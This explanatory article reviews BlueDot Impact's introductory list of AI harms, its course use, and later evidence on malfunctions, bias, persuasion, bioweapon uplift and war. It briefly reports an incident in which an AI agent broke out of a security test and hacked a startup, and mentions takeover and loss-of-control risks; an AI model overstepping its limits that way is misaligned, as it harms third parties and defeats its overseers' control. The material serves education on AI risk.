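# "What Risks Does AI Pose?": BlueDot Impact's introductory list of AI harms

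## The text, its origins and its use as a first reading

BlueDot Impact's *What risks does AI pose?* is an introductory text of about 3,000 words on the harms that artificial intelligence (AI) causes now or could cause later. Its fourteen headings include malfunctions, discrimination, bioterrorism, war and the loss of human control over AI systems, and the last covers risks that nobody has foreseen. Adam Jones (2024) wrote it for people starting a course on the subject. Pablo Stafforini's online bibliography dates it to 21 February 2024. In the opening paragraph, Jones says the text "compiles" explanations, mostly from earlier overviews by academics, and warns that it leaves out some risks for brevity.

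BlueDot Impact is a London-based nonprofit. Since 2022 it has run free online courses for people who want to work on AI safety, AI governance or biosecurity. At least three of the courses used Jones's text, including one on governance (the laws, standards and institutions that steer AI development) and one on alignment. Jones defines alignment as "making AI systems try to do what their creators intend them ..." (quoted in BlueDot Impact, 2024). Each week, participants in the governance course spent two or three hours on reading and exercises, then joined about five others on a two-hour video call with a facilitator, according to AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI Governance Course* (AI Safety Fundamentals was BlueDot's name for the series). Jones led the alignment course and later moved to the AI developer Anthropic, according to BlueDot's job advertisement *Senior AI Governance Specialist*.

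Writers on AI risk often sort it by cause. *Misuse* is harm that a person or group deliberately causes with an AI system. An *accident*, or malfunction, is unintended harm from a system that fails at its task or is used where it does not work. *Misalignment* means that an AI system tries to do something other than what its creators intend. *Systemic* (or structural) risk is harm from the way AI changes incentives, institutions or the balance of power, with no single culprit or fault. Jones's text is organised by harms and outcomes instead, though people often describe it as covering these four causes and it does touch on all of them. One outcome can have several causes. "War", for instance, includes a deliberate cyberattack on a rival's missiles, a flawed recommendation that a commander trusts too far, and a shift in power between states that nobody planned as an attack.

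### Three versions

The text grew out of an older, narrower document, *Overview of how AI might exacerbate long-running catastrophic risks*, which BlueDot wrote for the governance course that ran in the third quarter of 2023. A participant's syllabus, *AI Governance (Q3 2023 Cohort)*, lists it as the first reading of week 2. The document covered only catastrophes, under six headings: bioterrorism, disinformation, "Authoritarianism, Inequality, and Bad Value Lock-in", war, "Other Coordination Failures", and unknown risks. (Value lock-in is the lasting entrenchment of one set of values, which makes later moral correction very hard.) It left out AI systems that escape human control because the course covered them in other readings, including a separate BlueDot compilation in week 3 on why misaligned AI might cause catastrophe.

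In April 2024 BlueDot released a podcast recording of Jones's *What risks does AI pose?* The recording's chapter list has six "existing" risks, from harmful malfunctions to worker exploitation, followed by six "anticipated" risks, which are the headings of the 2023 document in the same order. The current version of the text drops the heading for coordination failures and adds three on loss of control, for a total of fourteen risks.

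| Heading | 2023 document | Recorded version | Current version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malfunctions, social connection, privacy, copyright, worker exploitation | no | yes, "existing" | yes |
| Discrimination | only a passage under inequality | yes, "existing" | yes |
| Disinformation | yes | yes, "anticipated" | yes, now among existing risks |
| Bioterrorism; authoritarianism, inequality and lock-in; war | yes | yes, "anticipated" | yes |
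| Other coordination failures | yes | yes, "anticipated" | no |
| Gradual loss of control, sudden loss of control, active takeover | no | no | yes |
| Unknown risks | yes | yes, "anticipated" | yes |

The order of the last two versions is an inference from their headings. The recorded version's headings match those of the 2023 document, while the current version's do not, so the recorded version most probably came between the 2023 document and the current version. The bibliography's February date and the recording's April date do not show when the current wording went online.

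Some of the 2023 material survives almost word for word. The section on war keeps the three routes to conflict, the four ways AI might weaken nuclear deterrence, and an identical footnote on whether drones could find submarines. Jones cut some closing lines on preventive war and added that faster decisions leave less time to calm a crisis. "Unknown Risks" still relies on a list of the combustion engine's unexpected effects, including urban sprawl and climate change, from a 2020 essay by Allan Dafoe, a scholar of AI governance. The main mechanisms by which AI might concentrate power also come from Dafoe. The text draws heavily on a 2023 overview of catastrophic AI risks by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. Nearly all of the bioterrorism section is a "lightly edited excerpt" from it, to which Jones added two studies with conflicting findings on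 how much a chatbot would help an attacker. The passages on value lock-in and long-lived dictatorships come from the same overview, so any agreement between Jones's catastrophic headings and those of Hendrycks and colleagues is not independent.

The heading that disappeared was the most plainly structural one. Under it, BlueDot had quoted Dafoe's argument that a race makes competitors cut corners on safety, and that the same pressure can erode any value that is a competitive disadvantage to keep, such as privacy or relative equality. BlueDot had also summarised a worry that AI systems might fail to bargain successfully with each other. Even skilled negotiators can miss a deal that both sides would prefer, since each has reasons to lie and neither can bind itself to keep a promise. If the negotiators are powerful AI systems and the stakes are high, the failure could be catastrophic. The current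 version keeps racing as one step in its account of gradual loss of control but omits bargaining failure, so a beginner who reads only Jones will not learn that anyone worries about it.

### How the list presents the field to a beginner

Jones puts present harms first. A 2023 document about catastrophe had included discrimination, with the comment that people often consider such issues separately. In Jones's text, discrimination is the second of fourteen headings. A newcomer reads about a driverless car that dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street well before reading about nuclear submarines, so the later headings look like a continuation of harms already under way.

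The fourteen headings are all at the same level. In the current version, only the opening paragraph separates existing risks from anticipated ones, and disinformation has already moved from the anticipated group to the existing one. This division has to be updated as the technology spreads, which may be a reason to keep it out of the headings.

Most of the sections on present harms use concrete cases, and Jones also uses one for a hypothetical danger. In response to the objection that people would never hand power to systems they cannot understand, Jones cites the British Post Office scandal, in which faulty accounting software with no AI in it led to the prosecution of hundreds of innocent people. Jones also acknowledges a fair number of doubts. For example, Jones calls the claim that recommendation algorithms push people to extremes "debated", and says it is "genuinely unclear" whether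 current training methods will produce systems that seek power. The text gives no probabilities or dates for the harms and does not rank them. Jones does not claim that the text is comprehensive, but BlueDot's podcast blurb calls it a "comprehensive overview".

The readings assigned with the list must have partly shaped what beginners took from it. The governance unit, BlueDot Impact's *The Promise and Perils of AI*, had seven core readings. They included *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay by Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, on the good that powerful AI could do, and a sceptical article titled *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*. The alignment unit, BlueDot Impact's *What is AI alignment?*, also had seven, but the others were introductions to the field and arguments for concern, such as *Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*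 and *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, and none argued against concern. In a third course, the list was the second reading in its unit, BlueDot Impact's *The Risks of AI*, after an article called *Deadly by Default*.

*Blue Dot AI Alignment Course*, a December 2024 blog post by one alignment participant, suggests that the mix of readings matters. The writer felt depressed after reading the *Stumble into AI catastrophe* piece, then relieved after reading Amodei's essay. This is one reader's reaction to a neighbouring text, but a course designer would probably want to know about it.

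BlueDot's optional lists included more dissent, as well as the full overview by Hendrycks and colleagues. In *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, Jones (2024) found that the alignment course's optional readings rarely drew more than 20 participants, though some people may have read them without ticking them off. If the governance course was similar, most participants knew the overview only through the excerpts in Jones's list. Core readings as a whole averaged 4.35 out of 5 across 6,118 ratings. These ratings measure whether people liked the readings, but they don't show whether people came away with an accurate picture of the risks.

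Discussion was the other check. BlueDot Impact's *Template Session Plan* for the same course has participants say in the first session whether any risks in the readings seemed "particularly interesting or realistic". In the second, they vote on statements such as "Good AIs will protect us from bad AIs" and discuss their differences with a partner. Jones reported that participants in the trial groups "agreed probably too much" for this to work well, and BlueDot tried other statements. People who apply for a course on AI alignment tend to be worried about AI already, so they will offer little resistance to a list of dangers.

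The podcast edition adds a prompt, missing from the written text, for listeners to "consider what different futures might look like" if different combinations of the risks came true. This helps because a list presents risks separately, even though one can contribute to another. Jones mentions a few such links in passing: disinformation makes societies worse at dealing with every other catastrophe, and a sudden jump in AI capability would give enormous power to whoever controlled the system, which connects to the risk of authoritarianism. The written text mostly leaves readers to connect the risks themselves.

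### Distraction and scale

Critics of the AI safety movement have long complained that talk of human extinction draws concern away from harms people already suffer. If they are right, a text that lists both biased hiring software and an AI takeover weakens readers' concern about the existing harms in its first half.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the complaint in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three preregistered online survey experiments in the United States and Britain, with 10,800 participants in all. Some participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, others read about its immediate effects on society, and others about its benefits. The researchers then measured how worried participants were about different risks. The catastrophic headlines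 raised worry about catastrophe without reducing worry about immediate harms. Respondents were much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential ones.

This is good evidence against the simplest form of the complaint, that people have a fixed amount of concern and worrying about one harm leaves less for another. It is weaker evidence about the effects of a course, because reading a few headlines involves much less exposure than weeks of study. The experiments also measured what people said they worried about, which tells us little about where money, research time or legislators' attention goes. People's careers are more limited than their concern. BlueDot Impact counts about 1,000 of its first 5,000 or so graduates in "high-impact jobs", and someone who takes a job in biosecurity is not spending that time on discrimination in hiring. Work on present harms could therefore lose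 people even if nobody's sympathy for present victims shrank, though nobody seems to have measured whether this happens.

The opposite objection to Jones's format, that a flat list hides differences of scale, looks stronger. Copyright infringement and bioterrorism have headings of the same rank. The later sections are mostly longer, which hints at the difference, but readers cannot learn from the text which harms could kill millions and which a court could put right. The 2023 document did not have this problem because everything in it was a potential catastrophe. When Jones added present harms, the list became broader and fairer to people who worry about them, but its items were no longer similar in scale.

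One argument for leaving the harms unranked is that experts disagree widely about how likely the catastrophic risks are, so a ranking would have to take a side that beginners could not yet judge. But severity can be separated from probability. A beginners' textbook from CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, classifies risks by cause and also by how many people they affect and how far they reach in space and time. According to the textbook, misuse, misalignment and systemic factors can each produce a global catastrophe. Jones could have conveyed severity in much the same way, without forecasting anything, by adding a line under each heading on how many people the harm could reach and whether society could recover.

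### From a list to threat pathways

In 2025 BlueDot announced that it would rebuild its courses. OpenAI's o3 model had surprised even experts the previous December, and BlueDot's staff judged that the existing courses were not comprehensive enough for what was coming. After more than fifty interviews, they organised the new courses around "defence in depth", an idea from nuclear and aviation safety that calls for several independent layers of protection so that no single failure leads to disaster.

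The usual starting point is now BlueDot Impact's 25-hour course, *AGI Strategy*. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most mental work as well as people can. The course teaches a few *threat pathways* instead of a list of harms. Each pathway is a chain of steps from an AI capability to a catastrophe, so students can see where it could be broken, which a heading in a list doesn't show. For a biological attack, they might ask who can get hold of a capable model, what its safeguards block, where the materials come from and how quickly anyone would notice an outbreak. Each question points to a different kind of defence.

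Two outlines of the course are in circulation. The one that accompanies the unit *Racing to a Better Future* has four pathways: power concentration, gradual disempowerment, catastrophic pandemics and the collapse of critical infrastructure. BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy* outline has three: loss of control, authoritarianism and biological misuse. The *AGI Strategy* outline is the later one and appears to be the current one, because it includes a lesson on responding to "the Hugging Face incident", in which an OpenAI agent broke out of a security test and hacked a startup that hosts AI models. *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (Cameron, 2026) reported the incident on 22 July 2026.

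Each of the three pathways corresponds to something in Jones's list, with his three headings on control merged into one. The course also asks participants for a judgement that Jones avoids in the list, since BlueDot tells applicants they will leave with "an opinion on which threats matter". But both outlines cover less than the list, with no pathway for war or for any of the six present harms with which Jones begins.

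## Harms from AI systems already in use

The list's first seven headings cover harms that AI already causes. Jones's examples all date from before March 2024. Since then, courts have closed some of the cases, and researchers have run experiments on questions that Jones had to leave open. A single case proves that a harm can happen, but a beginner also needs to know how often it happens, which is much harder to find out for most of the seven.

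### Individual malfunctions

In BlueDot Impact's "What Risks Does AI Pose?", Jones gives three reasons why AI systems' mistakes can go uncorrected: people trust computers too much, few can see how a model reached its output, and courts examine AI systems less closely than human procedures.

Jones's main example is a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a woman crossing the road, then fled. The impact threw her in front of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi ran over her and stopped. Its detection system did not register that she was underneath, so the taxi tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet (six metres). This account comes from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

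The next morning, Cruise employees described the crash to the federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, on a video call but left out the dragging. They tried to play a video of the crash, but a technical fault stopped the dragging from showing. Cruise sent NHTSA the video the same day, but left the dragging out of its written report and out of a further report ten days after the crash.

Jones could say only that investigators "alleged" concealment, but in November 2024 Cruise admitted to filing a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. Prosecutors can still pursue the charge if Cruise breaks the terms of the three-year agreement. NHTSA had separately imposed a $1.5 million civil penalty. California's regulator settled for $112,500, or $7,500 for each day Cruise withheld information, according to The Drive's *GM's Cruise Will Pay a Measly $112K to Put Robotaxis Back*. Mathews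 (2024) reported in *GM-owned Cruise reached a more than $8M settlement with pedestrian* that the injured woman received between $8 million and $12 million. General Motors later stopped funding Cruise and left the robotaxi business, according to KQED's *After Losing Billions, GM Ends Effort to Develop Cruise Robotaxis*.

The case is a poor example of Jones's point about black boxes. The car's failure was easy to explain and was recorded on video, but people at the company gave the regulator an incomplete account.

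Driverless cars from Waymo, Cruise's former rival, appear to be safer than human drivers. Waymo counts 0.67 injury crashes per million driverless miles up to June 2026, against an estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82% over 271 million miles. Seven of its crashes injured pedestrians, compared with about 93 expected from human drivers. These are the company's own calculations, and the human rate includes an adjustment for injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. But *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found a similar reduction of 81% in injury crashes using data from 2021 to 2024. For all crashes that a person would normally report to the police, the rates per million miles were 1.28 for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to Smart Cities Dive.

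Nobody can do the same calculation for Cruise, because companies do not have to publish their mileage and only Waymo does. IIHS counted 50 Cruise crashes serious enough to report to the police, but Cruise may still have been much safer than human drivers or much worse. A low average crash rate can also hide failures unfamiliar from human driving. A human driver who had just run someone over would probably get out and look before moving the car. Since every car in a fleet runs much the same software, one fault can be a reason to stop them all, as Cruise did across the United States.

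Jones's other example is Babylon Health's British health chatbot, which told users with possible heart-attack symptoms not to seek treatment. When a doctor complained, the company called him a "Twitter troll". It also said in 2020 that his roughly 2,400 tests had turned up only 20 genuine errors. Those figures give an error rate for his tests, but the tests were not a sample of real patients, and one missed heart attack matters more than many correct answers about colds.

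Later work suggests that testing a chatbot alone is not enough. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues gave medical scenarios to 1,298 people in Britain. Language models working alone identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than a control group without them. Those models are now old, but the failure lay largely in how people and the models communicated, which a better model does not automatically fix.

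### Discrimination

An AI system that learns from data reflecting past prejudice can reproduce and amplify it. Jones cites hiring systems trained on data from industries with little diversity, and algorithms in American criminal courts that kept African Americans in custody longer before trial. Jones adds that even an unbiased system can widen inequality if mainly wealthy and well-educated people know how to use it.

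The example from the courts is more disputed than Jones's wording suggests. In 2016 reporters at ProPublica examined COMPAS, a score that predicts reoffending. They found that among defendants who did not reoffend, it had rated about 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. The developer replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both findings can be true, because researchers later proved that no imperfect score can meet both standards of fairness when two groups have different recorded rates of reoffending.

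In hiring, even the direction of the bias varies. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan, 2024) found that three models for ranking documents favoured white-associated names in 85% of tests and women's names in only 11%. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks, 2025) found that chat models given realistic details about the employer instead favoured Black over white candidates and women over men, with gaps of up to 12% in interview rates. An employer therefore has to test the system it uses, because it cannot infer that system's bias from the history of its industry.

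### Reduced social connection

Jones groups three separate worries together. Recommendation systems may put people in *filter bubbles*, where they see only content that agrees with them. Ranking posts by engagement (clicks, replies and shares) may promote outrage. Chatbots that act as friends or partners may give people unhealthy expectations of human relationships. Each worry needs its own evidence, because feeds mostly affect how people regard their political opponents, whereas companion apps may affect whether people spend time with anyone.

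The evidence that filter bubbles cause polarisation is weak. Around the 2020 American election, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues reduced the content that about 23,000 Facebook users saw from like-minded sources by roughly a third, and the users' political attitudes did not measurably change (*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, 2023). When other researchers showed people more content from the opposing side, polarisation fell in one experiment and rose in another.

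Seeing hostile political content seems to affect polarization more than seeing content one agrees with. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of 1,256 American users of X before the 2024 election. A language model identified posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes. For a week, the extension moved these posts down some participants' feeds and added more of them to others'. Participants who saw fewer such posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100, than a control group. Those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate each shift to about three years of change in American partisan feeling.

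The shift is small for a treatment that removed about nine in ten of these posts, and nobody knows whether it would last or grow over years. The experiment also tested the effect of a type of content, not of X's own ranking. Hostile posts drew no more engagement than milder political ones, but political posts overall drew more than non-political ones. A feed that ranks by engagement could therefore spread hostility just by promoting political posts. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Smitha Milli and colleagues, 2025) supports Jones more directly. It found that Twitter's engagement ranking showed people more anger at the other side than a chronological feed did, and that users did not prefer the political posts it chose.

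Jones wrote that the results for companion chatbots were uncertain. Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital have since surveyed about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that a third had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used AI as a friend were lonelier, but the researchers warn that they cannot tell whether loneliness leads people to chatbots, chatbots make people lonelier, or something else explains the link. About 93% of respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so AI has not replaced human friends for most of this age group.

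An experiment from November 2026, which can separate cause from effect, suggests that AI use can make people lonelier in a way Jones did not consider. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Most used ChatGPT for practical tasks, and only about 3% of their conversation topics concerned relationships or personal reflection. The two-week group still became slightly less lonely than the one-day group (by 0.1 standard deviations) and saw more people in person. Some participants said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would normally have asked a chatbot.

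Zhao and colleagues found no significant change in mood or general well-being. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks later, though only 442 participants answered the follow-up survey. The effect is small, but it comes from ordinary use of a general assistant, which is far more common than having an AI partner.

### Invasions of privacy

Companies often use personal data in ways that people did not expect. Jones's first example is period-tracking apps. More than a third of women in Britain and the United States use them, and the apps sometimes share information with advertisers. An AI system that chooses advertisements could learn that people are easier to sell to after a miscarriage, even if nobody designed it to. The second example is a startup that trained facial recognition on 30 billion photos from the internet. Someone could use such a tool to list the visitors to a sexual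 health clinic. Stored data also becomes more dangerous when the law changes, as it did for abortion in the United States in 2022.

Both examples have since led to legal action. In August 2025 a California jury found that Meta had unlawfully collected data that women had entered in Flo, a period tracker. The data reached Meta through ordinary tracking code, so the case confirms the leak Jones describes but not that an AI system learns to exploit it. The startup that Jones leaves unnamed is Clearview AI, which the Dutch privacy regulator fined €30.5 million in September 2024. An American settlement approved in 2025 gave the people whose faces Clearview had collected a claim on 23% of the company's value, so they will gain more if it prospers.

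### Copyright infringement

Jones describes two ways AI can infringe copyright. Developers copy protected works to train their models, usually without asking. The models may then produce close copies, or let people get around copyright by reproducing an artist's style or removing the licence terms from open-source code. Jones says it is uncertain how the courts will respond.

In the United States the main issue has been *fair use*, a doctrine that permits some copying without permission. Courts consider, among other things, whether the copy serves a new purpose and whether it harms the market for the original. In June 2025, two federal judges in California applied the doctrine to training chatbots. Both ruled for the AI company on training, but for different reasons. William Alsup held that Anthropic could train on books because the use was highly transformative, but that it had no right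 to build a permanent library of pirated copies. Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the writers suing it had offered too little evidence of harm to their market. He added that such training would often be illegal, since a model can flood the market with competing works.

Anthropic settled the claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion, and the settlement received final approval in July 2026, according to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Rio Times, November 2026). On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had used case summaries from the legal database Westlaw to train a rival search tool. The court held that this was not fair use but distinguished the tool from generative AI, so whether training chatbots on copyrighted work is fair use is still an open question.

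The combined suits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft were also still pending in November 2026, according to the Authors Alliance in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*. They matter for Jones's point about outputs because the *New York Times* alleges that ChatGPT reproduced its articles nearly word for word, whereas the authors who sued Anthropic did not claim that its chatbot had reproduced their books for users. Even if a court found that training was lawful, it could still hold a developer liable for what its model produces.

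### Worker exploitation

Many AI systems depend on people who label data. To build a filter for violent or abusive material, a developer may need people to review and label thousands of examples. Jones explains that this work can damage their mental health, and that contractors in countries with weaker protections may underpay them, overwork them or use non-disclosure agreements to keep them quiet. The section names no company or country, although there were well-documented cases. In January 2023, for example, *Time* reported that Kenyan workers labelling abusive text for OpenAI, through the contractor Sama, took home less than $2 an hour.

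Evidence of psychological harm has grown since then. In December 2024 the *Guardian* reported that a Kenyan psychiatrist had diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 people who had moderated Facebook posts for the same contractor. They were suing Meta and had volunteered for assessment, so the rate among moderators generally can't be inferred from this figure. Their job also differed from labelling data for a model, though both involve looking at disturbing material for hours. In September 2024 a Kenyan appeals court ruled that workers could sue Meta in Kenya, although Meta had argued that it did not employ them there. If other courts rule the same way, outsourcing will protect technology companies from such lawsuits less than it has.

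### Disinformation

Jones's section on disinformation relies on a 2023 report by Josh Goldstein and colleagues, *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, which describes three ways language models may change propaganda. New *actors* may start producing it because it is cheaper to make. Propagandists' *behaviour* may change because they can produce more, tailor messages to individuals or argue with people live through a chatbot. The *content* may improve, especially when propagandists know little of their target's language or culture. A campaign is also harder to detect when each message is newly written than when the same one is pasted many times.

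Large experiments in 2025 confirmed that chatbots can change political opinions. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Models became up to 51% more persuasive with extra training for persuasion, and up to 27% more persuasive with better instructions. Tailoring messages to the individual added little, which counts against one of the fears in Goldstein's report. The most effective approach was to fill the conversation with factual claims, and the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

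Hause Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested chatbots before real elections. In the United States in 2024, a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. One that argued for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland in 2025, voters who opposed the chatbot's candidate moved by around 10 points. These are large effects for political persuasion, but the participants had agreed to the conversation, whereas a propagandist would first have to get strangers to pay attention.

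Evidence from outside the laboratory is less dramatic. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes. Political Misinformation Is Not an AI Problem* (2024), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan found that half of the cases involved no intent to deceive, and that people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. The cases came from a database of known incidents, so any undetected campaigns would be missing.

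Some of the predicted changes have nevertheless appeared. In January 2024 a political consultant paid a magician $150 to clone President Biden's voice, then used it in automated calls that discouraged people from voting in New Hampshire's primary. This fits the prediction about actors, since the forgery needed neither a state nor a large budget. *Generative propaganda* (Wack et al., 2025) found that a website linked to Russia published more articles on a wider range of subjects after it began using OpenAI's models. Readers found the articles about as persuasive as before. So far, there is better evidence that AI makes propaganda cheaper than that it has changed the result of an election.

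## Catastrophe and loss of control

The list's other seven headings are bioterrorism, concentrated power, war, three forms of loss of control, and unknown risks. Most of these harms have not happened, so the evidence comes from trials of what AI helps people do, theories of how states behave, and tests in which models misbehave.

### Bioterrorism

Jones cites two early studies that seem to disagree. RAND, an American research institute, compared attack plans that people wrote with and without a chatbot's help, and found that the models of the time "did not measurably change the risk". The other study, *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023), was led from MIT. Hackathon participants put openly malicious questions about a historical pandemic virus to two versions of Meta's Llama 2, one ordinary and one with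 its safeguards removed. The ordinary version mostly refused, but the altered one gave some participants nearly all the key information. Jones slightly overstates this as "all".

The two studies can both be right because RAND tested whether a chatbot adds to what an attacker could find online, while Gopal and colleagues tested how much information the safeguards withhold. The Gopal study had no internet-only comparison group, so it cannot show how much the model added.

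Later trials did have such a group, and they show that AI now helps beginners a great deal with planning and computer-based tasks. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, covers models released up to October 2025. It found that non-experts using AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory plan. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four task sets with expert scores. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, and about 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards.

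Laboratory work also takes practical skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete a series of tasks without a teacher. Half could use the internet and leading chatbots with some safety filters off, and the other half could use only the internet. In the chatbot group, 5.2% finished the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group. The chatbot group got further on 21 of 22 intermediate steps, though both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. So few people finished that the trial could not rule out a moderate benefit from chatbots: in a pooled estimate, the chatbot group's success rate on a typical task was 1.4 times the internet group's, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

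Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, read the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given wrong advice. This may help explain the 2025 result, which could otherwise be put down to a chatbot's inability to teach manual skill. Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes, and they handle badly worded questions better. The 2025 result is therefore weak reassurance about current systems, and researchers need to repeat the trial.

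All these trials tested beginners, but the known cases involve people with training. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used its chatbot for research that could have supported biological weapons, according to Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*. Jones's list omits a useful distinction by the biosecurity researcher Jonas Sandbrink, which the 2023 document from BlueDot Impact quoted. Chatbots mainly lower the barrier for less skilled attackers, while specialised biological design tools could let skilled ones make something worse than anything seen so far.

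### Concentrated power and value lock-in

Dafoe argues, in Jones's summary, that whoever has the best general-purpose AI could offer most customers the best deal on a wide range of services, and so collect an enormous share of the world's wealth. That would make seizing power more tempting. AI that did nearly every job as well as a person would also leave few jobs for people. The political effect of this, which Jones does not discuss, matters more here because a government that does not need its citizens' work or taxes has less reason to listen to them.

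The list next covers surveillance. Dictators have always needed large numbers of police, soldiers and informers, who may refuse orders. AI systems could censor, watch dissidents and operate weapons in their place. Many dictatorships have also fallen when the dictator died, but an AI system that helped run the state would not die. A regime that lasted indefinitely could lock in its values. Jones uses an example from Hendrycks and colleagues, in which developers who trained powerful AI in the 1960s would have built in moral views that many people accepted at the time.

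The first step looks doubtful at present. The UK AI Security Institute put the gap between the best proprietary models and freely downloadable ones at four to eight months, so no single seller has a monopoly. BlueDot's 2023 document also described a mechanism that fits the current market better. Few organisations can afford the data centres, computing power and data that advanced AI needs, so a handful of firms could hold too much power without any one of them winning. An existing government could take the surveillance step with tools it can buy, even without a single winner or mass unemployment. Lock-in would require much more. Developers now replace their models every few months and change how the models behave, so somebody would have to gain enough power to stop everyone else from doing this.

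### War

Jones describes three routes to war. In the first, AI weakens nuclear deterrence. A state hesitates to launch a nuclear attack because its victim could retaliate with whatever weapons survived. AI might help an attacker find submarines by analysing sensor data, steer missiles in mid-flight towards mobile launchers, disable weapons by cyberattack, or shoot down the few missiles the victim managed to fire.

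An attacker would need nearly perfect results. If it had an independent 90% chance of destroying each of ten launchers, at least one would still survive about 65% of the time. Jones notes in a footnote that submarine-hunting drones would have to search vast areas with limited sensors and short-lived batteries. But a government that merely fears losing its weapons may prepare to fire them at the first warning, which makes a false alarm more dangerous.

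The second route is accidental escalation. Analysts think armed forces are unlikely to give AI direct control of nuclear weapons. But a commander might still trust a flawed AI recommendation, or an autonomous weapon might start a fight that nobody ordered. Faster decisions also leave less time to calm a crisis. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system wrongly reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. An officer with less time, or more faith in the computer, might have passed the warning on.

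For the third route, preventive war, Jones quotes the political scientist Robert Powell as saying that large, rapid shifts in power "lead to war". But in the abstract of *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Powell wrote that they "can lead to war". War is destructive, so some peaceful division of what the two sides want would leave both better off than fighting. Powell asks why they sometimes fail to agree on one even when each knows the other's strength. His answer is that a rising state cannot bind itself to keep its promises once it is strong.

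In a simple example, two states compete over two periods for a prize worth 1 in each period, and the winner of a war keeps the prize from then on. One state is strong but declining. It has a 0.9 chance of winning a war now and would lose 0.2 from the fighting itself, so fighting now is worth 2 × 0.9 − 0.2 = 1.6 to it.

Suppose the declining state's chance of winning a war will fall to 0.3 in the second period. The most its rival can offer now is the whole of the first period's prize, worth 1. In the second period, the rival could fight with a 0.7 chance of winning and lose 0.1 to the fighting, for an expected value of 0.6. It will not settle for less, which leaves at most 0.4 for the declining state. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.4 = 1.4 to the declining state, so it attacks.

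The rival gets only 2 × 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.1 from the early war. Both sides would do better with a deal worth 1.65 to the declining state and 0.35 to the rival. But the rival would have to give up 0.65 in the second period, when it could get more by going to war, so nobody would believe its promise.

If the declining state's chance falls only to 0.7, the rival can secure 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 by fighting later. Peace can then be worth up to 1.8 to the declining state, so the two can make a deal. With these costs, the declining state attacks if its chance will drop below 0.5. Powell's general rule is that bargaining fails when the amount the rising state can secure by force grows by more than a war would waste. Here a war wastes 0.3, while the amount the rival can secure grows by 0.5 in the first case, from 0.1 to 0.6, and by only 0.1 in the second.

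AI could produce such a shift if one government expected another's economy or weapons to leap ahead. Powell also shows that the advantage of striking first can cause war in the same way, because a state that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to attack. This connects two of Jones's routes, because AI that made a surprise nuclear attack more effective would also make waiting more dangerous. But the example assumes both sides know the odds. Nobody can yet say how much military power a lead in AI gives, so a government might start a war to prevent a shift that would not have happened.

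### Gradual loss of control

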